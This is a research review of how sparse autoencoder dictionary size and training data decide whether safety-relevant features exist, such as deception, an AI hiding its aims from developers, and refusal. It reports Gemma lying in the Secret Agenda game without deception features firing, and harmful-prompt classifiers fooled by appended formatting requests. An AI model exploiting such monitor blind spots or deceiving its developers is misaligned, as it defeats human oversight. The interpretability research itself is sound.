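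A larger dictionary also doesn't always contain a better feature for a known concept. The researchers tried to classify text using the single best feature from each GPT-2 dictionary, for example to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Larger dictionaries helped on some datasets but not others. They recommend trying several sizes for each task.

### How to match safety-relevant features across dictionaries

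The same approach could show which of the 68 features from the 34M dictionary are new. All three Claude dictionaries describe the same layer, so their directions are directly comparable. For each 34M feature *i*, one would find the most similar direction in the 1M dictionary:

$$s_i = \max_j \, \cos\!\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\,34\mathrm{M}},\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\,1\mathrm{M}}\big)$$

A high value suggests that a feature has a counterpart, and a low value suggests that it is new. The cut-off has to suit the model. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, where features above 0.4 tended to duplicate information.

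This test takes little compute because it needs only the dictionaries. But two features can have similar directions and still activate on different text. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, Peng and colleagues found one whose direction was close to that of the letter "a" feature in their largest dictionary. The feature in the smaller dictionary was active on only 24% of the examples beginning with "ab", compared with 95% for the one in the largest.

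A second test therefore runs the same text through both SAEs and measures the correlation between the features' activations. The two tests often give similar results. For GPT-2 features with a cosine similarity above 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in similarity of activation. In the embedding models, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match by direction in every larger dictionary, and 60–66% had one by activation.

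Correlation alone would miss many cases of splitting, though. Suppose a narrow feature is active on a share *q* of the tokens that activate a broad one, and never on any others. If both are rare and we consider only whether they are on or off, their correlation is about

$$\sqrt{q}$$

If eleven features split the San Francisco tokens equally, each would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the original feature, so all eleven would count as new at a cut-off of 0.7.

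Measuring overlap in each direction would help. If the 1M betrayal feature were active on nearly every token that activated the treacherous-turns feature, but most tokens that activated the betrayal feature did not activate the treacherous-turns feature, the treacherous-turns feature would be a refinement of the betrayal feature. If no 1M feature or small group of 1M features covered the treacherous-turns tokens, the treacherous-turns feature would more likely be new.

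The text sample would have to be large, since an average 34M feature activates on at most about 260 tokens in 10 million.

Researchers would also need at least one more dictionary of a million features, trained from a different random initialization. A feature missing from one 1M dictionary might appear in another of the same size, in which case finding it didn't require a larger dictionary.

### Safety-relevant features in small open dictionaries

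Features in open models are better evidence that a large dictionary isn't necessary. The Gemma Scope dictionary that DeLeeuw and colleagues searched has only about 16,000 features, and several are labeled as being about deception or secrecy. Those labels may be wrong, but other Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size have secrecy and deception features that promote tokens at least loosely matching their labels.

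A dictionary of 16,384 features is 64 times smaller than Anthropic's 1M dictionary and 2,048 times smaller than its 34M one. These ratios are only a rough guide, because different models may represent different numbers of concepts. The labels that DeLeeuw and colleagues list are also broad, and none describes anything as specific as a betrayal delayed until a trigger occurs.

If a dictionary of 16,384 features is large enough to include deception in Gemma, Claude's 1M dictionary probably has general deception features too. The appendix lists only one feature from the 1M dictionary under deception, perhaps because the researchers looked for deception mostly in the 34M dictionary.

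## How does a concept's frequency decide whether it gets a feature?

The more often a concept occurs in an SAE's training text, the more likely the SAE is to have a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues measured this with ordinary words, such as the names of chemical elements and vegetables, and found that the threshold frequency for having a feature falls as the dictionary grows. If the same threshold applies to safety concepts, even a small dictionary should have a feature for lying, but the concept of an AI hiding its aims from its developers may be so rare that only the largest dictionaries have a feature for it.

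### Checking which concepts have features

The researchers wanted to know how completely their dictionaries covered a family of concepts, for instance whether every major city had a feature. They checked each concept in three steps:

1. They gave Claude a short prompt ending with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They had Claude write automatic labels for the five most active features.
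3. A person read the labels and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

The standard was fairly strict. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" did not count, while one about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", just barely did.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. A model can evidently know about something that its dictionary has no feature for, or at least none that this search can find. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a borough feature that was only the sixth most active or had a vague label.

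To see what decides whether a concept has a feature, the team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each word's frequency by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for the word with a space on either side. This measure is crude because it counts the verb "lead" as the metal and would miss any name followed by a comma.

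Even so, elements that appear often in the text almost always had features, while those that appear rarely did not. The frequency threshold was similar in all four categories.

### The threshold

Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}}$$

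| Dictionary | Alive features (approx.) | Concept has an even chance of a feature at roughly | The average alive feature is active on fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 1 token in 1 million | 1 token in 3,400 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 39,000 |

When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features, the results for all three dictionaries fell on nearly the same S-shaped curve. The threshold is therefore gradual, with some concepts well above it lacking a feature and some well below it having one.

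The rule allows a rough estimate of the compute needed to find rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 80 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must also grow 80-fold. Compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would grow by a factor of almost 7,000 if the same share of features died.

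In practice, researchers may not train on that much data. Templeton and colleagues found that as available compute increased, the optimal number of features grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps. Minimizing the loss with a fixed amount of compute could therefore leave each rare concept with fewer examples, making it harder to learn. They concluded that the field needs much more efficient algorithms, and suggested reducing the compute needed to run SAEs or the data needed to train them.

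It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in Claude's training data or in the SAEs'. The two datasets were very similar, so a word that is rare in one is rare in the other. Claude may have had too few examples of the rare elements to form clear directions for them, or it may have the directions and the SAE had too few examples to learn them.

### Why the threshold is so much lower than the average activation frequency

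A concept at the threshold for the 34M dictionary occurs once in 12 million tokens, but the dictionary's average feature may be active about 300 times as often. The ratio is the same for all three dictionaries, because it equals L0:

$$\frac{\text{average activation frequency}}{\text{threshold frequency}} \approx \frac{L_0 / n}{1/n} = L_0$$

Here *n* is the number of alive features, and L0 is just under 300 at most.

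Common features raise the average, which explains part of the gap. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their threshold may be related to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the *n*th most common item is 1/*n* as common as the first. If the activation frequencies of 12 million features followed this law exactly, the average feature would be active about 17 times as often as the rarest.

The remaining factor of up to 18 likely arises because a feature activates on many tokens that the word search doesn't count. For example, a feature for a city might activate on several tokens in the city's name, on later sentences about the city and, weakly, on text about other places.

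A feature that activated only on the counted word, once per 12 million tokens, would have a 43% chance of counting as dead.

If a deception feature in the 34M dictionary is active on 1 token in 40,000, that doesn't mean the concept of deception is 300 times as frequent as the threshold for getting a feature.

### Why common concepts come first

A simple model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explains why frequency should matter. Suppose concept *i* is present on a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of tokens, and the SAE's loss rises by 1 each time the concept is present and the dictionary has no feature for it. With a feature, the loss rises only by the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

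$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

Giving a concept its own feature reduces the loss most when the concept is common. A dictionary with *N* features therefore has the lowest loss if it has one feature for each of the *N* most common concepts, and a larger dictionary adds features for the next most common ones.

Vision models provide a small example of a concept too rare to get a feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with human labels on bird photographs. For "purple underparts", the four images that most strongly activated the best-matching features showed no such bird. The researchers attribute this to the small number of purple-bellied birds in the data, but they did not test this by adding more, and the dictionary had only 256 features.

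The size of a concept's effect on the activation probably matters too. The model by Michaud and colleagues treats all concepts as equally strong, but representing a concept that changes the activation a lot reduces the SAE's reconstruction error more than representing one that barely changes it. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found evidence of this by shrinking trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Keeping the features with the highest average squared activation gave a better reconstruction than keeping the most frequent ones. A rare safety concept might therefore get a feature early if it has a large effect on the model's activations.

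A larger dictionary might also use its extra features on concepts it already covers. This could happen with concepts that lie on a curved shape, or manifold, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. In toy experiments, SAEs could keep lowering their loss by covering a circle with more, narrower features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million features in which only the most common concept could keep taking up features in this way. That concept took up nearly all of them, and the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

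They don't know whether this happens in real models. Their best evidence against it comes from artificial manifolds where the concept's strength varied as well as its position, which they consider more realistic. On these manifolds, SAEs used about two features per dimension and gained little from more. If real SAEs did behave like the simulated one, the threshold would fall much more slowly as the dictionary grew. The Claude results show no sign of this slowdown up to 12 million alive features, since the threshold stayed close to 1 divided by the number of alive features.

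### Applying the rule to deception

Templeton and colleagues tested their rule only on single words, so applying it to deception is an inference. The rule gives very different results for three concepts that someone worried about deceptive AI might look for.

**Lying in general.** If the rule also holds for Gemma 2, a dictionary of 16,384 features should have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in about 16,000 tokens. Lying in all its forms, including accusations and novels about it, is very likely more common than that, and Gemma Scope dictionaries of this size have features that promote words such as "lied" and "concealing". Rarity would therefore be a poor explanation if a dictionary with millions of features had none for lying.

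**An AI hiding its aims from its developers.** This is a much narrower subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give a very loose upper limit on how much web text discusses it. To train language models on text that hardly mentions AI, they listed terms that would catch general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of a 500-billion-token collection, but most of that text presumably has nothing to do with AI systems deceiving their developers.

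A calculation with invented numbers shows how close to the threshold the concept might be. Suppose one in 10,000 of the flagged documents is about an AI hiding its aims, and one token in 100 in those documents expresses the idea. The concept's frequency would then be

$$0.093 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{11\text{ million}}$$

This estimated frequency is about the threshold for the 34M dictionary and a tenth of the threshold for the 1M dictionary. If either guess behind the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the concept would be clearly above or below the 34M threshold. Broader ideas about dangerous AI must be more common, and the 1M dictionary has a feature for AI escaping human control.

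The SAEs' training data didn't include Claude's own kind of conversation, so it had almost no examples of an assistant deceiving the person it is talking to. If a concept's frequency decides whether it gets a feature, a larger dictionary trained on the same text would not help, because an SAE can't learn a feature from examples that aren't in its training data.

A feature learned from other text might still activate in such a conversation. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but many features also respond to images. The insecure-code feature responds to both vulnerable programs and discussions of vulnerabilities. The researchers therefore hoped that a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a safety problem would also respond to real instances of it. For example, a feature for human lies might activate when an assistant lies. The Secret Agenda experiments are discouraging,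 since most features labeled as deception stayed inactive while Gemma lied.

### Does a complex idea need its own feature?

The concept of an AI hiding its aims from its developers combines several ideas, unlike an element or a vegetable. A model might represent it by activating its directions for AI, concealment and software companies together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The reconstruction can therefore preserve a concept that has no dedicated feature.

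If the model represents deceptive AI in this way, someone monitoring it would need to look for the combination, which even a small dictionary might be able to express. The threshold rule matters most if the model instead has a separate direction for deceptive AI.

Testing the rule on safety concepts would require counting how often they occur in text, which a word search can't do. A language model could read the text instead, as Claude did when Anthropic measured the sensitivity of the brain-science feature. But if a concept occurs once in 12 million tokens, the 20 million tokens in that study would contain fewer than two examples on average. Finding 100 examples would take about 1.2 billion tokens, or more than 9 million snippets of the length Claude rated.

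Four models trained by Tice and colleagues could help show whether the language model's training data or the SAE's matters more. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text without the flagged documents. For the other two, the team added artificial documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other. Researchers could train an SAE of the same size on each model, using the same text. If a feature for deceptive AI appeared only for the models trained on more text about it, the concept's frequency in the language model's training data would matter. If the feature appeared equally often for all four, the SAE's training text would be the more likely cause.

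### A mathematical guarantee for common concepts

Peng and colleagues have proved that, under certain conditions, a dictionary must include concepts that are common enough. They call this the recovery principle.

They assume that a model has a fixed set of *M* basic concepts, or atoms, each with its own direction, and that exactly *K* of them are present in any input. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*. A dictionary of *m* features, with *m* smaller than *M*, is certain to have a feature for atom *i* if

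$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m), \qquad T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

*C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. *T*(*m*), the tail mass, is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m* most common. An atom is safe if its frequency exceeds *T*(*m*) by a factor of *C*.

The theorem assumes that the SAE uses at most *K* features per input and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that no atom is present every time some other atom is, although a second theorem covers some families of broad and narrow concepts.

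The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A dictionary containing the *m* most common atoms would make errors only on inputs that include a rarer one. The best possible error is therefore small when the tail mass is small.
2. A trained dictionary with an error close to the best must then reconstruct most inputs that contain a common atom accurately.
3. Consider all inputs made from one particular set of *K* atoms. If the dictionary reconstructs them well, some set of *K* learned features must cover almost the same space of activations. This is the hard step, because the dictionary could in principle use different features for different inputs. The proof shows that nearby inputs need similar sets of features, so in some region a single set must do all the work.
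4. Take several sets of atoms that have only atom *i* in common. The matching sets of learned features also overlap, and the overlap is a feature that points in nearly the same direction as atom *i*.

Peng and colleagues also had a computer check their proofs in the language Lean. How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly frequency falls from common atoms to rare ones. Suppose it follows a power law, with *p*<sub>*i*</sub> proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. For α above 1, the tail mass is approximately proportional to *m*<sup>1−α</sup>, so the condition becomes

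$$i^{-\alpha} \ge \text{constant} \times m^{1-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad i \le \text{constant} \times m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The number of atoms with a guaranteed feature therefore grows like *m*<sup>1−1/α</sup>. The table gives this quantity for a dictionary of 12 million features, without the constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| α | Growth with dictionary size | Value for 12 million features |
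|---|---|---|
| 2 | *m*<sup>1/2</sup> | 3,500 |
| 1.5 | *m*<sup>1/3</sup> | 230 |
| 1.2 | *m*<sup>1/6</sup> | 15 |
| 1.1 | *m*<sup>1/11</sup> | 4 |
| 1 (Zipf's law) | no growth | 1 |

At α = 1, the guarantee nearly vanishes. The tail mass is then proportional to ln(*M*/*m*), and the condition becomes

$$i \le \frac{1}{C \ln(M/m)}$$

If a model has ten times as many atoms as the dictionary has features and *C* is 1, the right-hand side is only 0.43, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a feature even for the most common atom. To guarantee features for the 1,000 most common atoms, the dictionary would need 99.9% as many features as there are atoms.

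Real dictionaries seem close to this unfavorable case. In three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Peter and Søgaard found that activation frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, and fell faster among the rarest features. But they measured this on only 100,000 tokens, too few to conclude much about the rarest features.

Michaud and colleagues measured still lower exponents, 0.74 and 0.57, in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. (They infer from these slopes that concept frequency falls more steeply, apparently because they overlook a 1 in their own formula.) The theorem gives no useful guarantee for exponents that low. But all these exponents were measured on features rather than concepts, and splitting and absorption could make the frequencies of the two quite different.

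Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. They trained SAEs on artificial data with up to 4,096 known atoms, and the SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem applies to any dictionary with a low enough error, so its guarantee doesn't reflect anything else that training does well.

The theorem supports the general idea that common concepts get features first, but it doesn't guarantee features for rare ones, including those that matter for safety. The experiment on Claude is more encouraging because it found features for many concepts that occur only once in several million tokens. However, it covered only a few hundred words, and the pattern may not hold for other kinds of concept.

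### Common features recur in larger dictionaries

Researchers can test a prediction of the recovery principle without knowing the true atoms. If every dictionary includes the most common atoms, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

The embedding-model dictionaries described earlier fit this prediction. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

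Features that were fairly strongly active on a larger share of texts were more likely to recur. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen feature that recurred was more common by this measure than a randomly chosen one that didn't 80–92% of the time.

Larger dictionaries contain more rare features, and a smaller share of their features recurred. For Google's gemini-embedding-2, one of the two models Peng and colleagues studied, 48.5% of the directions in the 32,768-feature dictionary had a match in both larger ones. Most of the missing matches seem to be due to chance, because a second dictionary of the same size, trained from a different random start, matched only 54.5% of the first one's directions. Chance may therefore partly determine which of the rarer concepts get a feature.

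These results may not apply to Claude's SAEs, which work on single tokens rather than whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory on the residual stream next.

### Features that may be too rare to find

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that sparse autoencoders may be unable to extract most of a model's features. The largest Claude dictionary has features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, Claude must have at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary contains, and the missing features must be correspondingly rarer.

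He made a similar argument about people. Claude knew who Olah was, but the researchers were far from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. There might also be features for particular passages the model has memorized, and these could be both numerous and extremely rare.

Olah compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but whose influence they can observe. SAEs first revealed the most common features and now reveal rarer ones. He wrote that without a major breakthrough, it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency. The threshold rule suggests why, since a dictionary with 100 times as many alive features would need about 100 times the data and 10,000 times the computing power.

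The argument depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. Claude might instead combine directions for coffee, a neighborhood and a few letters of the shop's name, just as it might represent New York City with two broader features. It could then know a hundred facts about a neighborhood without needing a hundred more features. The London boroughs are slightly better evidence that features are missing, because a borough is more like the neighborhoods that do have features, but Claude could represent boroughs as combinations too.

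Olah adds that the rarest features are less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable for reconstructing activations, where a feature active once in a billion tokens hardly affects the average error. The argument is weaker for safety, because a model that deceives its developers once in a billion tokens could still do serious harm, and SAE training would give that token no more weight than any other.

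This could change if researchers find versions of dictionary learning that are orders of magnitude more efficient, which Olah thought possible but very uncertain.

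## Does changing the dictionary's training data reveal missing features?

Often it does. In several experiments, researchers left the language model unchanged, trained its SAE on more relevant text, and found features that had been missing or much vaguer before. In the clearest case, a dictionary trained on web text had only a broad feature for mentions of harm, while one of the same size trained on chat had a feature for the moment before the model refuses a request. But better data doesn't recover every missing feature, and choosing it requires some idea of what to look for.

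### Keeping the language model fixed

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a missing feature was due to Claude's training data or the SAE's, because the two were so similar.

A feature may be missing from an SAE because the language model's activations don't contain the information or because the SAE's training text included too little of the concept. Training the SAE on text with more of the concept, while keeping the language model the same, can separate these causes. If the feature then appears, the information was already in the activations, and the SAE's earlier training data caused the absence.

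A small amount of added text can make a rare concept much more common. Suppose the concept has frequency *p* in ordinary text and *q* in the added text, and the added text makes up a share *m* of the mix. Its new frequency is

$$p' = (1-m)\,p + m\,q$$

By the earlier rough estimate, the idea of an AI hiding its aims occurs once in 11 million tokens. If it occurs once in 100 tokens of the added text, and that text supplies one in 11,000 of the SAE's training tokens, its overall frequency rises to about one in a million. By the threshold rule, the 1M dictionary would then have an even chance of containing a feature for the concept. Without the added text, the dictionary would need to be about 11 times larger to have the same chance. This assumes that the threshold depends on the SAE's data and not the model's, which the test is meant to check.

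A new feature might respond to the style of the added text instead of its subject, so researchers should test it on examples from another source. They should also keep the dictionary size and the amount of training text the same, and train several SAEs from different random starts. Even a feature that passes these checks might combine several of the model's directions.

Failing to find the feature is harder to interpret, because the model may not represent the concept, the added examples may be poor, or the method may be unable to isolate the feature.

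### Adding text about biological weapons

In September 2024, Anthropic reported that even its 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. The researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data, a technique called oversampling. They then checked which features best predicted whether a biology prompt was harmful.

The most relevant features without the added text concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. When the training data included that text, the most important feature responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned dispersing viral particles.

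Anthropic presents this result as preliminary and doesn't report several details needed for a careful comparison, including the share of added text, the size of the new dictionary, and the number of relevant features before and after. The original 34M dictionary had a feature related to engineering viruses to spread more easily or do more harm. The added text may therefore have produced more detailed features on a subject the dictionary already partly covered.

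A month later, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they trained a new 1M dictionary with extra biology text. Oversampling this text improved the classifier on every test set except the one labeled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the text added to the SAE's training data, so part of the improvement may come from that resemblance.

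The study also shows how synthetic examples can mislead a classifier. Its classifiers had learned to treat requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or a list of keywords, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers appended each of three such requests separately to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The classifiers learned this from their own training prompts, not from the SAE's training data, but text written to fill a gap in a dictionary could contain similar patterns.

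The format of the training text mattered as well as its subject. Bricken and colleagues found that if the language model was trained on conversations with "Human" and "Assistant" tags, the text used to train the SAE and the classifier should have those tags too. The original Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on text that contained no conversations in that format.

### Refusal in web text and in chat

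Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran a much better-controlled test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. They trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, one using text from The Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and the other settings were identical. They also wrapped the passages from The Pile in the model's chat format, so the format alone can't explain any difference between the two SAEs.

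They compared how well the two dictionaries captured the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified earlier. To compute it, they took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation at the end of the harmless instructions from the average at the end of the harmful ones. The refusal direction gives researchers a known target for judging an SAE, which they rarely have.

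If the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations, the constant offset cancels and the direction becomes a sum over features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \Big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\Big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each bar denotes an average strength over the instructions. Features that are much more active on one kind of instruction contribute the most.

The chat dictionary reconstructed the direction more accurately and with far fewer features. A single feature from the chat dictionary matched the direction at least as well as 32 features from the web dictionary combined. The three features with the largest differences were also easier to interpret in the chat dictionary. Most of them respond to the markers between turns in the chat format.

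| Rank | Dictionary trained on chat | Dictionary trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Markers at the end of a harmful request | Markers, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| 2 | Markers at the end of a harmful request, often a sexual one | Line breaks and some markers, often in text about chemistry |
| 3 | Markers at the end of a harmless request | Markers at the end of a harmless request |

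The web dictionary did have a feature related to refusal. The feature closest to the refusal direction often activates on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers think it represents references to harm in general. This fits the threshold rule, because The Pile has plenty of text about harmful things but probably few harmful instructions to an assistant.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether the features affect behavior by removing each one's direction from the model at every layer and token and giving the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the web feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction. The researchers checked some of the answers to make sure the model still produced sensible text.

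Average reconstruction quality gave little warning of the problem:

| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

On chat, the web dictionary explained only about 6 percentage points less of the variance than the chat dictionary did, yet it had no clean refusal feature. The table also shows that, with the number of features fixed, the chat dictionary was worse on web text.

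The team then trained two more SAEs on the base model, before it was fine-tuned for chat. The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text. So for this direction, the SAE's training text mattered more than whether the model had been fine-tuned for chat. The experiment didn't vary the text used to train the base model, so it can't show how much that text matters.

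The amount of text can't explain the result either. A dictionary trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text.

The evidence still comes from one very small model, and the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination. They also didn't try a larger dictionary trained on web data, which might have had a refusal feature too.

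The deception features that stayed inactive in the Secret Agenda game may have a similar limitation, responding to writing about deception but not to a model deceiving someone. The refusal experiment makes this more plausible, but it didn't test deception.

### Retrieving rare text from an ordinary collection

Researchers can sometimes search for existing training examples instead of writing new ones. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of examples, search a large collection for similar text, and continue training an existing general-purpose SAE on what they find. They call the result a specialized SAE.

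The main experiment used physics text and an SAE with 16,384 features for the language model Gemma 2B. Using about 9,200 tokens of physics papers, the researchers retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, the web collection on which the SAE was originally trained. They trained one copy of the SAE further on this text and, for comparison, another on the full collection. Both copies therefore trained on text from the same collection, but with different proportions of physics.

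The researchers measured how many words in physics papers were among at least one feature's ten most promoted tokens. The specialized dictionary covered many more of the rare words, which were often physics terms. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results. Promoted tokens are only a rough check, though, because a feature that promotes a rare word may not activate every time the concept occurs.

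The SAE worked better on new text when the researchers retrieved its training data by meaning rather than by keyword, especially when the new text was physics instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the SAE had adapted to the format of the examples.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialized features are useful for a task. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed features that carried information about gender and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as female professors.

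| Dictionary | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 features | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 4,096 features | 48.6% | 78.8% |

The researchers used five biographies to find the 8 million tokens for the specialized SAEs. A dictionary trained on these tokens did slightly better than the full general dictionary, which was eight times its size, so relevant text can sometimes make up for a smaller dictionary.

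Some of the specialized dictionary's improvement might have come from additional training rather than from the choice of text. The small general dictionary consisted of 4,096 of the original features, with no further training. The specialized dictionary started from the same features and was then trained on the retrieved text.

The team also tried changing the loss so that rare cases count for more. Their method, called tilted risk minimization, replaces the average loss over *N* examples with

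$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

where *L*<sub>*j*</sub> is the loss on example *j*. When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest single loss. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3, but the tilted loss is about 7.6 at *t* = 1 and approaches 9 for large *t*. Training then concentrates on the example that the SAE reconstructs worst.

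In a small language model trained on children's stories, tilted training reduced the largest errors, including those on rare words, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, specialized SAEs with more tilt covered a larger share of the rare words, but many of their features were broader. The researchers expect broader features to be better for detecting rare concepts and worse for precise steering. Tilted training can also be slower and less stable.

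### Training on conversations

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that features from their original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models did poorly at detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They suspected this was because the SAEs had trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model.

Training new SAEs entirely on conversations improved detection about as much as fine-tuning existing ones did. But fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between SAEs and linear probes, which were nearly perfect on the same task.

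The researchers then added the prompts used to train their detectors to the SAE's fine-tuning data, in some cases repeating them. This made no significant difference, although it should have been close to ideal oversampling, since the prompts contained exactly what the researchers wanted to detect. Resetting some of the SAE's features before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, didn't help either.

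The Qwen and Gemma results may differ because the studies used different tasks. Kissane and colleagues used plain harmful and harmless instructions. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They also tested on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A feature that works well on obvious requests could easily fail on disguised or misleading ones. The models and SAE designs also differed.

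A lack of conversations in the training text seems to explain only part of the poor performance on the harder task. If it were the only cause, adding the relevant prompts should have helped more.

Google DeepMind now routinely includes conversations in its SAE training data. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a base Gemma 3 model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and fine-tuned the SAEs on the resulting conversations. The largest dictionaries have about a million features.

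These pairs are useful but don't isolate the effect of the training text, because the language model changes along with it. Replies to ordinary users may also contain very little deliberate deception, in which case a dictionary trained on them could still lack a feature for it.

Fine-tuning an existing SAE can take much less data than training a new one. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier report from the team behind the Qwen experiment, describes fine-tuning a base-model SAE for Mistral-7B on 5 million chat activations. The result was about as sparse and accurate as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens of chat. But sparsity and accuracy are averages here, and a behavior that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about five times in 5 million. That is probably too few examples for the SAE to learn a feature for the behavior, even if its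 average reconstruction is good.

### How many features survive a change of data?

Peng and colleagues measured how training data affects whole dictionaries, rather than looking for particular features as the earlier experiments did. Using the two embedding models described earlier, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one with no such datasets. They then counted how many directions in one dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in another.

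Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. Matching by activation instead of direction gave 22–61%. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

The SAE matches are unlikely to be coincidental. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of the smaller model's embeddings, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity within about 0.05 of zero. The similarity of the collections doesn't seem to be enough to explain the matches either, since principal components from the same collections rarely matched.

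Features common in both collections were more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts. A concept common in only one collection may get a feature in only one dictionary.

Between 41% and 74% of the directions had no match, but the change of data was not the only reason. In the retraining experiment described earlier, which used the same text and a larger dictionary, only 54.5% of the directions had a match. The most similar collections had about the same match rate, 59%, so switching between them may matter little more than retraining. The lower match rates, down to 26%, suggest that other changes of data have a substantial effect.

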